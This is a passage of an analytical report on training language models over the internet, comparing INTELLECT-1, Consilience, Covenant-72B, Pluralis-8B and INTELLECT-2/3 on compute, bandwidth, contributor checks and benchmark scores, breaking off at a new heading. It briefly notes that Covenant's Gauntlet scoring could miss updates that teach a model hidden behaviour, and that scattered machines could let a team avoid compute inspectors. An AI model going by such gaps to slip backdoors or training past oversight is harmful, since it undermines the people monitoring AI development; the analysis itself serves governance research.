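| Main trouble | Unreliable links; loss of 4 servers at once | Ended after 6% of the planned text | Fewer peers than planned; loss stopped falling | Constant turnover; incomplete averaging |

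Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and 15 times as much as Pluralis-8B. Pluralis-8B, the most recent run, is the smallest because Pluralis wanted to test whether weak GPUs on slow connections could train a model at all.

### INTELLECT-1: rented servers on three continents

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 between 10 October and 22 November 2024. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe a run that began with four servers and grew to 14, spread over as many as eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia. They thank 30 contributors, including companies such as Hugging Face and many individuals known only by online handles.

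Many of these contributors probably never owned a server. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people could take part only by using Prime Intellect's platform to rent H100s that the company had selected, for around $20 an hour. So a contributor could pay for a machine in a commercial data centre without knowing how to run it.

The servers used DiLoCo, taking 100 inner steps in 38 minutes and then averaging their pseudo-gradients around a ring, in which each server passes data to the next. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were also in Asia. The servers thus spent 96%, 86% and 83% of each round computing, respectively.

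These times also indicate how fast the connections were. The servers sent each of the model's 10 billion numbers in 8 bits, or 10 gigabytes in total. Averaging around a ring requires each server to send and receive roughly twice that. Moving 20 gigabytes in 469 seconds takes about 340 megabits per second (Mb/s), which a good home fibre connection can reach.

The 83% figure covers only the normal cycle of computing and exchanging. Jaghouar and colleagues were about 80% of the way through training at step 74,700, so the full run had roughly 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. Each round took 38 minutes of computing, for a total of about 25 days, and exchanges at the slowest median speed would have added five more. But the run lasted 42 days, so the servers spent only about 60% of the time on useful computing.

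Adding new servers accounts for little of the missing 12 days. The team paused the whole run for 30 to 60 minutes while a new server downloaded the model, because letting the others continue had caused small jumps in the new server's loss. These pauses came only every few days, so they add up to a day at most. Outages and restarts probably account for much of the rest.

The first problem was with the connections. Early in the run, fast links sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, and the slowest link in a ring limits the speed of the whole ring. The team then used a program that continuously measured the links and rearranged the ring to avoid the worst ones. The private network that joined the servers also slowed communication, especially between continents, but the team's communication software couldn't work without it.

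Losing a single server did little harm. Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any server that sent none for six seconds. But when 4 of the 12 active servers disappeared at once, the loss threatened the stability of training, and the team restarted from a saved copy. Teams that train on borrowed machines have to expect this kind of failure, because contributors who rent from the same data centre can all lose their machines at the same time.

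### Consilience: 6% of the planned training

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* announced Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters to be trained on 20 trillion tokens of text. Training it would have taken about 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 80 times as much as INTELLECT-1. Consilience was the first run on the company's Psyche network, which uses an improved version of DeMo.

Psyche divides training into epochs of, for example, 500 steps. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants and issues a random number that determines which text each machine trains on. Contributors can join or leave between epochs, so the owner of an idle GPU can lend it until a paying customer appears. If a machine crashes during an epoch, the others report it, the program removes it, and the remaining machines train on its share of the text.

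Nous Research restricted the run to approved contributors and had not yet found a practical way to check strangers' work. Its idea was to give two machines the same text and compare their updates. But even honest contributors' machines rarely produce identical updates, because GPUs round numbers differently depending on the order of calculations, and the way DeMo selects what to send magnifies small differences. The check must therefore allow some difference to avoid rejecting honest contributors, but if it allows too much, an attacker can gradually steer the model with slightly wrong updates.

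The contributors probably used data-centre machines. Nous Research chose a model small enough to train on a single Nvidia DGX-class server, which implies that every participant would need one. The company ran an earlier test, with a 15-billion-parameter model, on computing power from Oracle, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and two other providers, according to Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*.

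The Consilience run stopped after 1.2 trillion tokens. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research described this as a choice and mentioned no technical failure, saying that the run had proved its point and that the company was moving "from provability to performance". Weak results may have played a part. The model had processed more text than INTELLECT-1, but when Lidin and colleagues tested it, it did no better than guessing on a standard test of knowledge.

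The company then used Psyche for smaller jobs. By October 2025, Psyche Foundation, the non-profit that publishes the network's models, had released several with about 4 billion parameters. Their names indicate that they were trained to compare different mixtures of training text. Nous Research also began post-training a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, a large company that had already done the pretraining, the most expensive stage. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents the result as Nous Research's first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche.

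### Covenant-72B: scoring the work of strangers

Covenant AI tested whether each update improves the model, which avoided the problem of comparing updates. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, runs on the Bittensor blockchain, which rewards contributors whose work it accepts. Each round has six stages.

1. Every peer trains for 20 minutes on text that the system has assigned to it, then uploads its compressed update to a cloud folder that the other peers can read.
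2. A program called the validator makes quick checks on all the updates, such as whether the peer started from the current version of the model.
3. For a sample of peers, the validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies the peer's update and measures the loss again.
4. It runs this test both on the peer's assigned text and on other text. An honest update should help most with the text the peer trained on. If it helps more with other text, the peer gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's update.
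5. The validator combines the results with the peer's past record and selects up to 20 updates.
6. All peers download the selected updates, scale down any that are unusually large, and apply the average.

Lidin and colleagues report that, on average, 24.4 peers submitted updates and the validator used 16.9 of them. They kept slightly more peers active than the run could use, so that a replacement was always ready. That explains some of the unused updates, but an average of three places went unfilled, so many of the others probably failed Gauntlet's checks. Gauntlet tests only whether an update improves the model's predictions, so it could miss one that also teaches the model some hidden behaviour.

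Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 peer IDs over the run. They treat this as a minimum for the number of participants, since an ID can change owners. But one owner could also hold several IDs, so the number of separate people or firms could be lower than 70. This hardly matters for Covenant AI, because Gauntlet evaluates the work regardless of who did it.

Covenant AI didn't approve participants in advance, but each peer needed at least eight B200s, which were among Nvidia's most powerful data-centre GPUs. In practice, only people who owned or could rent such an expensive server could take part. An average round had 16.9 peers, and therefore at least 135 B200s.

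Participation was also lower than the team had planned. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, usually falls on a schedule fixed in advance. Around inner step 80,000, the team realised that the available peers would need more steps to process the planned amount of text, so it held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again.

A second problem appeared around step 110,000, when the loss stopped improving. The team reduced the size of the outer step from 1 to 0.65, which helped. Neither problem stopped the run, but someone who understood training had to notice each one and choose a remedy.

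### How ordinary was Covenant's internet connection?

Lidin and colleagues report that the peers in their run used ordinary internet links, limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads per node, and that communication took only 70 seconds per round. A calculation with the SparseLoCo settings shows that these figures are inconsistent if a node means a whole server.

- **Values sent.** Each peer sends 64 of every 4,096 values, or one in 64: 72 billion ÷ 64 = 1.125 billion values.
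- **Size of one update.** Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position: 1.125 billion × 14 bits = 15.75 gigabits, or about 2 gigabytes.
- **Total download.** 17 updates × 15.75 gigabits ≈ 268 gigabits, or 33 gigabytes.
- **Speed needed.** 268 gigabits ÷ 70 seconds ≈ 3.8 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

That is nearly eight times the stated limit. At 500 Mb/s, the downloads alone would take about nine minutes. Uploading one update at 110 Mb/s would take 143 seconds, twice the reported total. If both limits applied to the whole server and the transfers happened one after the other, the peers would spend about 64% of each round computing instead of 94.5%.

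The numbers do fit if the limit applies to each GPU. A server with eight GPUs could then download at 4 Gb/s and upload at 880 Mb/s. It would need about 18 seconds to upload its update and 67 to download the others, close to the reported total of 70 seconds.

A smaller test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 peers also suggests that the limits applied to each GPU, not each server. Lidin and colleagues report the same limits and a communication time of 12 seconds. With the same compression, the transfers would take about 9 seconds if the limits applied to each GPU, but about 68 seconds if they applied to each server. This is an inference, because the paper uses the word "node", but the results of both tests are hard to explain another way.

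Covenant-72B therefore shows that distant data centres can train a model together without dedicated fibre, but not that homes can. To match the run's connections, a home would need about 15 times the upload speed of the 60 Mb/s home connection in Epoch AI's example, and a download speed of 4 Gb/s, which few homes have.

Lidin and colleagues point out that INTELLECT-1's peers waited 8.3 minutes per round for a model one-seventh the size. Much of the difference comes from better compression, because INTELLECT-1's method would have had to move about 144 gigabytes each way for a 72-billion-parameter model. But some of it comes from faster links, since INTELLECT-1's own 20 gigabytes would have taken only 40 seconds to transfer at 4 Gb/s.

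### Pluralis-8B: hundreds of consumer GPUs

Pluralis is the only one of the four companies that has trained a model mainly on small GPUs. Avraham and colleagues ran Pluralis-8B from 14 May to 23 June 2026. They excluded the most powerful data-centre GPUs to test their system, Agora, under difficult conditions. Contributors needed 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a download speed of at least 200 Mb/s and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds.

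Of the 330 nodes that took part, 55% used an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, which are gaming cards. Another 22% used the L40S, a data-centre card, and the rest used workstation cards. Contributors could use modest hardware because Agora split the model into seven stages, and each contributor stored only four of the model's 32 layers.

Many of the machines in this run were probably servers that owners had filled with consumer gaming cards to rent out, rather than home computers. The median node had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming PC has, and a download speed of 703 Mb/s. The run shows that cheap GPUs can train a model of this size, but it gives less evidence about home computers.

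Judging by the published figures, contributors also did not supply most of the computing power. Pluralis ran the first stage on 8 nodes of its own and the last stage on 16. Each of the five middle stages ran on 4 Pluralis nodes and about 12 from contributors. The company's 24 nodes in the first and last stages provided 30% of the total computing power. If its 20 nodes in the middle stages were as fast as those 24, Pluralis provided about 56% in all.

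Agora admitted only about 60 contributors at a time. During the run, it received requests to join from 612 different internet addresses, and only 208 ever got in, usually after waiting several hours. Agora capped the number partly because additional copies of a stage drift apart between averaging rounds, which makes the model learn less well. For the same reason, Avraham and colleagues added no more nodes to the last stage, even though it was slowing down the others. They were limited by how many copies the method could tolerate, whereas Covenant AI had trouble finding enough peers.

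#### Turnover and averaging

Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. A new node could not help immediately because the copy of its stage that it downloaded was already out of date. It first spent 400 steps receiving averaged weights without training, then 100 steps processing text without affecting the average. At about 50 seconds per step, this took seven hours, and a contributor who left sooner added nothing to the model.

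With gradual entry, Avraham and colleagues saw no jumps in the loss as new nodes joined. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. INTELLECT-1 had to restart after losing a third of its servers, but the two cases are not equivalent, because Pluralis's own nodes kept every stage running.

Outside contributors slowed the system down. The machines find each other through a shared directory, and lookups took nine to ten times as long once outsiders joined. Averaging weights across copies of the middle stages took up to eight times as long, and machines often received only part of the averaged weights. They kept their own values for the rest until the next round of averaging, 400 steps later. The copies therefore drifted apart at times, though this had no measurable effect on the loss.

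#### What 63% efficiency means

Pluralis measured efficiency differently from the other teams, dividing the tokens processed per second by the GPUs' total advertised computing power. Agora processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens per trillion FLOP of advertised capacity. A data-centre run of a similar model on H100s achieved about 6.7, so Agora was 63% as efficient.

This is a stricter measure than the share of time spent computing, because it also accounts for GPUs that wait for work or work slowly. The GPUs in the middle stages were busy less than half the time. Some of this idle time was intentional, since Avraham and colleagues kept spare capacity in those stages so that departures would not hold up the run.

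The model also learned nearly as well as one trained in a data centre, with a slightly higher loss. But the data-centre run used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison measures only the effect of unreliable machines, not the effect of those methods. That run also lasted only 27,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for Pluralis-8B.

Pluralis also seems to have stopped its run early. Its learning-rate schedule covered 154,900 steps, enough for one pass through its 1.3-trillion-token dataset, but the learning rate was still above 60% of its peak when the run ended. Models usually improve noticeably as the learning rate approaches zero, so completing the schedule would probably have brought the loss below the final 2.41.

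### What stayed central

Every run spread the computing over many machines but left control with the core team. Avraham and colleagues admit that their run was "not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", though they hope to remove that requirement later. The controls the teams kept concerned admission, averaging, storage and the training schedule.

**Admission.** Prime Intellect and Nous Research chose their contributors. Covenant AI let anyone submit updates, but its validator chose which ones to use. Before a machine could join Pluralis's Agora, the Authorizer checked its hardware and connection and confirmed that it was running unmodified software. The Authorizer then issued a short-lived credential that the machine needed to connect to other nodes.

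**Averaging.** INTELLECT-1's servers averaged their updates among themselves, but relied on a central list of which servers were online. Covenant-72B's peers each calculated the same average from the updates that the validator had selected. In Pluralis-8B, only the company's own nodes calculated averages, because a contributor who left partway through would have spoiled the result for everyone in that stage.

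**Storage.** Covenant-72B's peers exchanged all their updates through Cloudflare, a large internet company, and downloaded training text from online storage that the team had filled in advance. Psyche's contributors could download saved copies of Consilience from Hugging Face or from each other. Pluralis saved a copy of its model to commercial cloud storage every 500 steps, and new contributors started from that copy.

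Pluralis could assemble the full model at any time, because it ran nodes in every stage and managed the saved copies. One of its main claims, that no single party ever holds the whole model, was therefore true only of the contributors, who never had more than part of it.

All four teams chose the model, the training text and the learning rate, and they had to keep making decisions during training. Prime Intellect planned for this by holding the learning rate constant for most of the run, so it could decide how long to train once it knew how much hardware people would lend. Pluralis had to keep supplying text to 745 programs, which fed it into the first stage. Around step 52,000, too few of these programs were active, and the whole system slowed down even though the GPUs were available.

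Contributors took no part in these decisions and only had to install software or pay for a server. A core team can rent nearly all of the central services from cloud companies, so running them does not require an office, but renting does leave account and payment records with those companies.

### Since July 2026

As of early December 2026, Covenant-72B still seems to be the largest model publicly pretrained over the internet, by both parameters and training compute.

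The DiLoCoX test used a larger model, but it was a controlled experiment of only 4,000 steps, according to 0G, the company behind it. 0G also reports that the model's loss was 7.7% higher than with ordinary data parallelism, so earlier coverage was too generous in describing "almost no loss of quality".

New volunteer projects are much smaller. In December 2026, CrowdGPT was inviting people to train a model together on their own computers. Its model, *Crowd-v1*, has about 658 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Covenant-72B. More than a third of Crowd-v1's parameters represent the vocabulary. CrowdGPT released the model with random weights, so it can't yet produce coherent text. The model's page had recorded 712 downloads in the previous month, which indicates some interest but doesn't show how many people are contributing computing power.

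## Reinforcement learning runs over the internet

In pretraining, every machine calculates changes to the weights, and the machines have to keep combining those changes. In reinforcement learning, most machines only run the model, producing attempts at maths or programming problems, and a smaller group uses the scored attempts to update the weights. The machines that produce attempts don't have to exchange anything with each other.

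Prime Intellect tried reinforcement learning over the internet in spring 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a run open to anyone with suitable hardware. Its launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, presented reinforcement learning as the first chance for decentralised training to match the best models. In November, the company released INTELLECT-3, which it had trained in a single cluster.

### Why this stage suits scattered machines

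In such a run, a contributor's machine downloads much more data than it uploads. It downloads the current weights, which took up 62 gigabytes for INTELLECT-2, and sends back only text, scores and some data for checking. At four characters per token, an attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, so all 4,096 attempts in one INTELLECT-2 batch would come to about 160 megabytes. This imbalance suits home connections, which usually download much faster than they upload.

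Generating attempts also takes less memory than training, because the machine doesn't store gradients or AdamW's running averages. If a machine is slow or goes offline, the run loses only that machine's attempts.

The remaining problem is that by the time new weights reach a contributor, the training cluster is already working on the next version. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets contributors' machines carry on with a slightly outdated copy of the model instead of waiting for the next version, as they would in synchronous reinforcement learning. An outdated copy does less harm here than an outdated gradient does in pretraining, because a correct solution to a maths problem is still correct even if an older version of the model produced it.

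*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested how much delay a model tolerates. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned as well from attempts up to four steps out of date as from fresh ones. The test used a context of only 2,048 tokens, much shorter than in the main run, so it is encouraging but limited evidence for larger models.

### One cycle of asynchronous reinforcement learning

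INTELLECT-2 repeated five stages, which overlapped in time.

1. **Sending the weights.** The training cluster passes its latest weights to relay servers, which forward them to contributors in pieces. This took 14 minutes on average.
2. **Generating attempts.** Each contributor's machine receives a set of problems and produces 16 attempts at each one.
3. **Scoring.** A program on the same machine gives an attempt 1 point if the answer is right, or if the code passes every test, and 0 otherwise. It subtracts a small penalty if the attempt is longer or shorter than the prompt requested.
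4. **Checking.** The machine uploads its attempts, and programs called validators look for signs of cheating.
5. **Updating the weights.** Once the cluster has 16 usable attempts at each of 256 problems, it adjusts the weights eight times and sends out the result.

The update depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same problem. In the simplest version, an attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The INTELLECT-2 software discarded such groups and collected more attempts until it had a full batch.

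In the main run, sending the weights took 14 minutes and contributors then needed about 29 minutes to fill a batch, for a total of about 43 minutes. The cluster took 21 minutes per step, so it could complete about two steps in that time, which matches the two-step delay the team chose. A contributor downloading at 200 Mb/s, the minimum for Pluralis-8B, would have needed 41 minutes just to receive the weights and would have fallen at least one more step behind.

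Keeping the training stable was harder. The update multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, r. This ratio is the token's probability under the weights being adjusted divided by its probability at the start of the step. The standard formula limits r when the advantage is positive but not when it is negative. If r reached 100 for a token with an advantage of −0.25, the result would be −25, large enough to disrupt training. Jaghouar and colleagues capped r at 4, which would reduce the result to −1.

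The cap helped, but larger models still became unstable as training went on. The team also limited the size of gradients and switched off a widely used tool for speeding up code because it had caused training to collapse in tests. Contributors could take part without the technical knowledge that the core team needed.

### INTELLECT-2: many generators, one trainer

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning. Over two weeks, the team did several runs using 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming problems.

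Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes took part in INTELLECT-2, which it still considered the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run at the end of 2025. Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors, one of whom has an online handle that matches the name of an author of the paper. If both counts are complete, the average contributor supplied about 45 nodes.

According to the paper, consumer GPUs can do this work, but the model's 62 gigabytes of weights would take at least three 24-gigabyte gaming cards, so an ordinary gaming PC could not have held it. Some contributors supplied full H100 servers.

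Jaghouar and colleagues estimate that contributors used 4 to 4.5 times as much computing power to generate attempts as the cluster used for training. If this ratio counts FLOP, contributors would have had to generate at least 12 tokens for every one that the cluster trained on, because training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. The run would then have discarded more than 90% of what they generated. It seems more likely that the estimate measures the capacity of the GPUs instead of the work they did. As Epoch AI explains, the speed of a GPU's memory limits generation, so generation occupies the GPU for longer than the arithmetic alone would require.

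On either reading, contributors supplied about 80% of the computing power, but one trusted cluster made every change to the weights. INTELLECT-2 therefore shows that strangers' machines can generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, but it provides no evidence that scattered machines can update the weights.

### How the team checked strangers' work

Nous Research had found no practical way to check strangers' pretraining updates. Reinforcement learning attempts are easier to check because a model generates text one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once.

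Prime Intellect checks contributors' work with a method called TOPLOC. While a contributor's machine generates an attempt, the software records a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model, up to 100 times faster than the contributor generated it, and compares the fingerprints. The fingerprints won't match if the contributor used a different model or a compressed version of the correct one. Recording them slows the contributor's machine by only about 1%.

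The validators also looked for three ways of cheating that fingerprints alone would miss:

- **Choosing easy problems.** The software assigned problems using a formula based on the machine's address, the step number and how many files the machine had already submitted. A validator could repeat the calculation to confirm that the contributor had worked on the right ones.
- **Stopping early.** Short attempts cost less to generate. An attempt therefore had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker that the model considered reasonably likely, with a probability above 10%.
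- **Generating text with a cheaper model.** A contributor could use a small model to generate the text and the correct one only to make the fingerprints. The correct model would then assign very low probabilities to many of the tokens, and the validators tested for that pattern.

The system penalised and expelled contributors who failed a check. Validators could save time by checking only a random sample of the attempts, because contributors couldn't predict which ones would be checked.

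The scores were harder to trust. Contributors' machines calculated them, and the only check Jaghouar and colleagues describe for them is that they fell within a permitted range. Unless the validators also recalculated the scores, a contributor could have submitted genuine attempts with false scores.

### Did the model improve?

INTELLECT-2 scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B on four of the five benchmarks that Jaghouar and colleagues reported.

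| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The team attributes the drop on IFEval to training only on maths and programming. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, although this was one of its training goals.

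Differences this small may be chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. On the smallest benchmarks, scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across runs. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and INTELLECT-2's gain of 2.2 points is less than one question. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs and reporting the spread. The INTELLECT-2 results include no margins of error, so they don't establish that the model is better than QwQ-32B.

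Kryś and colleagues cited this study as evidence that INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than its starting model, though they were unsure whether the distributed procedure was the cause. The study's main results table doesn't support the comparison, because it covers only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The figure may have come from the study's online leaderboard.

Like INTELLECT-2, ordinary reinforcement learning runs often produced little improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. Most showed no statistically significant improvement over the original. INTELLECT-2's small gains are therefore not evidence that using scattered machines did any harm.

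Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) argues that large further gains were hard to get because QwQ-32B had already had so much reinforcement learning. The company suggested starting from a newer model or using better training problems. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a run with the same model and problems in one cluster, which the paper doesn't include.

### INTELLECT-3: back to one cluster

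Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe a larger project that did not use scattered hardware for training. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model published by the Chinese company Z.ai. The model has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for any one token. Prime Intellect worked on it for two months with 512 H200 GPUs, in 64 servers connected by a fast data-centre network.

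The team first trained the model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They then used asynchronous reinforcement learning on 60 of the servers, with 44 generating attempts and 16 updating the weights. Prime Intellect says in its announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, that it recognised the value of asynchronous training while working on INTELLECT-2. The method is useful even inside one building, because no machine has to wait for the slowest attempts to finish.

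Neither the announcement nor the technical report says why the company returned to one cluster, but the technical details suggest several reasons.

**Fine-tuning needs fast links.** In supervised fine-tuning, all 512 GPUs helped update the weights, so they had to exchange data constantly. The team's first method for this overloaded even the cluster's 400-gigabit network.

**INTELLECT-3 was too big for most contributors.** At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights take up 212 gigabytes and need at least nine 24-gigabyte gaming cards to hold them. Sending the weights at INTELLECT-2's average speed would have taken 48 minutes, or about two of INTELLECT-3's 25-minute training steps. That delay alone would probably have been tolerable, since the run accepted attempts that spanned up to eight versions of the weights.

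**The tasks were harder to run on strangers' machines.** In some tasks, the model worked as a software engineer, running commands and editing files for up to 200 turns. The team prepared more than 20,000 software environments for these tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues had already warned that tasks involving file access would need stronger isolation than INTELLECT-2 provided.

**Prime Intellect was selling training infrastructure.** It was about to offer customers a hosted version of the software, and Sacra's profile *Prime Intellect* says the company uses its research to develop the infrastructure it sells. A successful run in a conventional cluster was a better advertisement for that product than a run over the internet.

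The company had the software and experience to use scattered machines, but still preferred a single cluster when it could get one. Its return to a cluster does not show that reinforcement learning over the internet had failed. A team trying to avoid inspectors might choose scattered machines despite the inconvenience.

INTELLECT-3 still relied partly on scattered hardware, because many of the programming problems it was trained on came from SYNTHETIC-2, a dataset that Prime Intellect had generated on a decentralised network. According to Epoch AI, SYNTHETIC-2 used pipeline parallelism. Generating a dataset is even easier to distribute than reinforcement learning, because the model's weights don't change and contributors need to download them only once.

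Other researchers have continued to work on delivering new weights and handling the loss of machines. *AuroraRL* (2026) presents a system for fast, fault-tolerant and cheap reinforcement learning over a decentralised network. It cites a finding that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model. If that holds for large models, a cluster could send contributors only the changed weights, which would greatly reduce the largest transfer in each cycle.

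### Starting from another company's model

Prime Intellect released the three INTELLECT models, which have 10, 32 and 106 billion parameters, within about a year. It pretrained only the first. It built INTELLECT-2 on a model that Alibaba had pretrained and INTELLECT-3 on one from Z.ai, so the tenfold increase in size doesn't show that the company learned to pretrain larger models.

Prime Intellect's own work did improve INTELLECT-3's scores, as a comparison with Z.ai's post-trained version of the same base model, GLM-4.5-Air, shows. In tests by Senghaas and colleagues, INTELLECT-3 scored about 6 points higher than Z.ai's version on both AIME tests and 8 points higher on LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. It was only about 1 point ahead on GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which contain very difficult expert questions. Both teams reached high scores, which suggests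 that much of the capability was already in the base model.

The amounts of text also suggest this. The datasets for INTELLECT-3's first phase of fine-tuning contained about 217 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion, 68 times as many. The main fine-tuning datasets also contained reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model had generated, so INTELLECT-3 benefited from a third company's work.

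A small team can therefore produce a strong model without having pretrained a comparable one. INTELLECT-3 is good evidence that its developers can post-train a large model, but weak evidence that they could pretrain one at the frontier. That would require assembling trillions of tokens of text, designing the model and keeping a much larger run stable for months.

This approach also depends on other companies continuing to publish their models. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised training could matter more if those companies stopped, because it would offer another source of open models. Their argument applies to pretraining over the internet. Teams that only post-train would have only the models already published, though they could keep improving those for some time.

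Such a team would still need a central cluster, but it could be small. In INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning stage, 16 servers with 128 GPUs in total made all the updates to a 106-billion-parameter model. If contributors elsewhere generated the model's attempts at the training tasks, inspectors looking for a large data centre would find only those 16 servers.

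## How far the resulting models are from the frontier

Covenant-72B, the largest model anyone has publicly pretrained over the internet, performs about as well as open models from mid-2023. Covenant AI trained it with over 1,000 times less computing power than the largest runs of late 2025, and the frontier has advanced since then. Models trained this way are fewer years behind the frontier in capability than in computing power, because a team starting today can use better training text and methods than the frontier companies had a few years ago.

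### Training compute

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs distributed over the internet had used between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The ratio best fits the top of that range, which would put the frontier at about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. On that basis, Covenant-72B used about 1,250 times less compute than the frontier, Consilience 2,000 times less, INTELLECT-1 10,000 times less and Pluralis-8B almost 20,000 times less.

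A developer with 1,250 times Covenant AI's compute could train a model with 35 times as many parameters on 35 times as much text, or about 2.5 trillion parameters and 39 trillion tokens.

The gap has probably widened during 2026, though leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in frontier runs grows about fivefold a year, so another year at that rate would bring them to 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A frontier data centre of late 2025, running for 100 days at the speed Epoch AI estimates, would do 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If the largest runs today match either figure, they use between 5,000 and 6,500 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's run.

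### Network speed

Epoch AI also compared hardware speeds. It put the largest active network it could find, Covenant AI's Templar, at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could train at about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>, or roughly 300 times as fast, assuming its chips use 8-bit arithmetic and reach 30% of their advertised speed.

However, the settings that Lidin and colleagues published for the Covenant-72B run imply a much slower network:

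- **Text per round.** 16.9 peers × 192 passages × 2,048 tokens × 30 inner steps ≈ 199 million tokens.
- **Arithmetic per round.** 6 × 72 billion × 199 million ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.
- **Time per round.** 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication make 1,270 seconds.
- **Speed.** 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> ÷ 1,270 ≈ 6.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second.

This is 13 times slower than Epoch AI's figure and about 4,400 times slower than the Atlanta data centre. The run needed about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or at least 80 days, whereas at Epoch AI's speed it would have taken six days. Extra participants can't explain the difference, because the run never combined more than 20 peers' updates in a round. Epoch AI may have counted the hardware's advertised speed instead of its actual speed.

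The Atlanta data centre could do all of Covenant-72B's pretraining in about 27 minutes.

### Benchmark scores

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two earlier internet-trained models and three that other developers trained in data centres. They used seven multiple-choice tests and gave the models no worked examples. The table shows scores on four of the tests and the average of all seven. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and the other two test common sense. A model that guessed would score about 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on the other three.

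| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 6.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 57.7 |
| Consilience (internet) | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B (internet) | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 69.6 |
| LLM360 K2 (data centre) | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 69.3 |
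| Llama 2 7B (data centre) | 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 70B (data centre) | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B beat both earlier internet-trained models on every test. It was level with K2 on average and slightly behind Llama 2 70B, which it beat on only two of the seven tests.

The two Llama 2 models give a rough idea of the score to expect from a given amount of compute. Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens, and the larger one used ten times the compute and scored 10 points higher on average. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, Covenant-72B should have scored 68.9, slightly less than it did. INTELLECT-1 should have scored 59.8, about 2 points more than it did, so it performed like a model trained in a data centre with around 60% of its compute.

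Consilience should have scored about 67 but scored 49. Despite using more than three times the compute, it did worse than Llama 2 7B on all seven tests. Slow links are unlikely to be the main reason. Nous Research stopped the run after 6% of the planned text, probably while the learning rate was still high, and the training text included code and many languages other than English, which these tests don't measure.

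### How fair the comparison is

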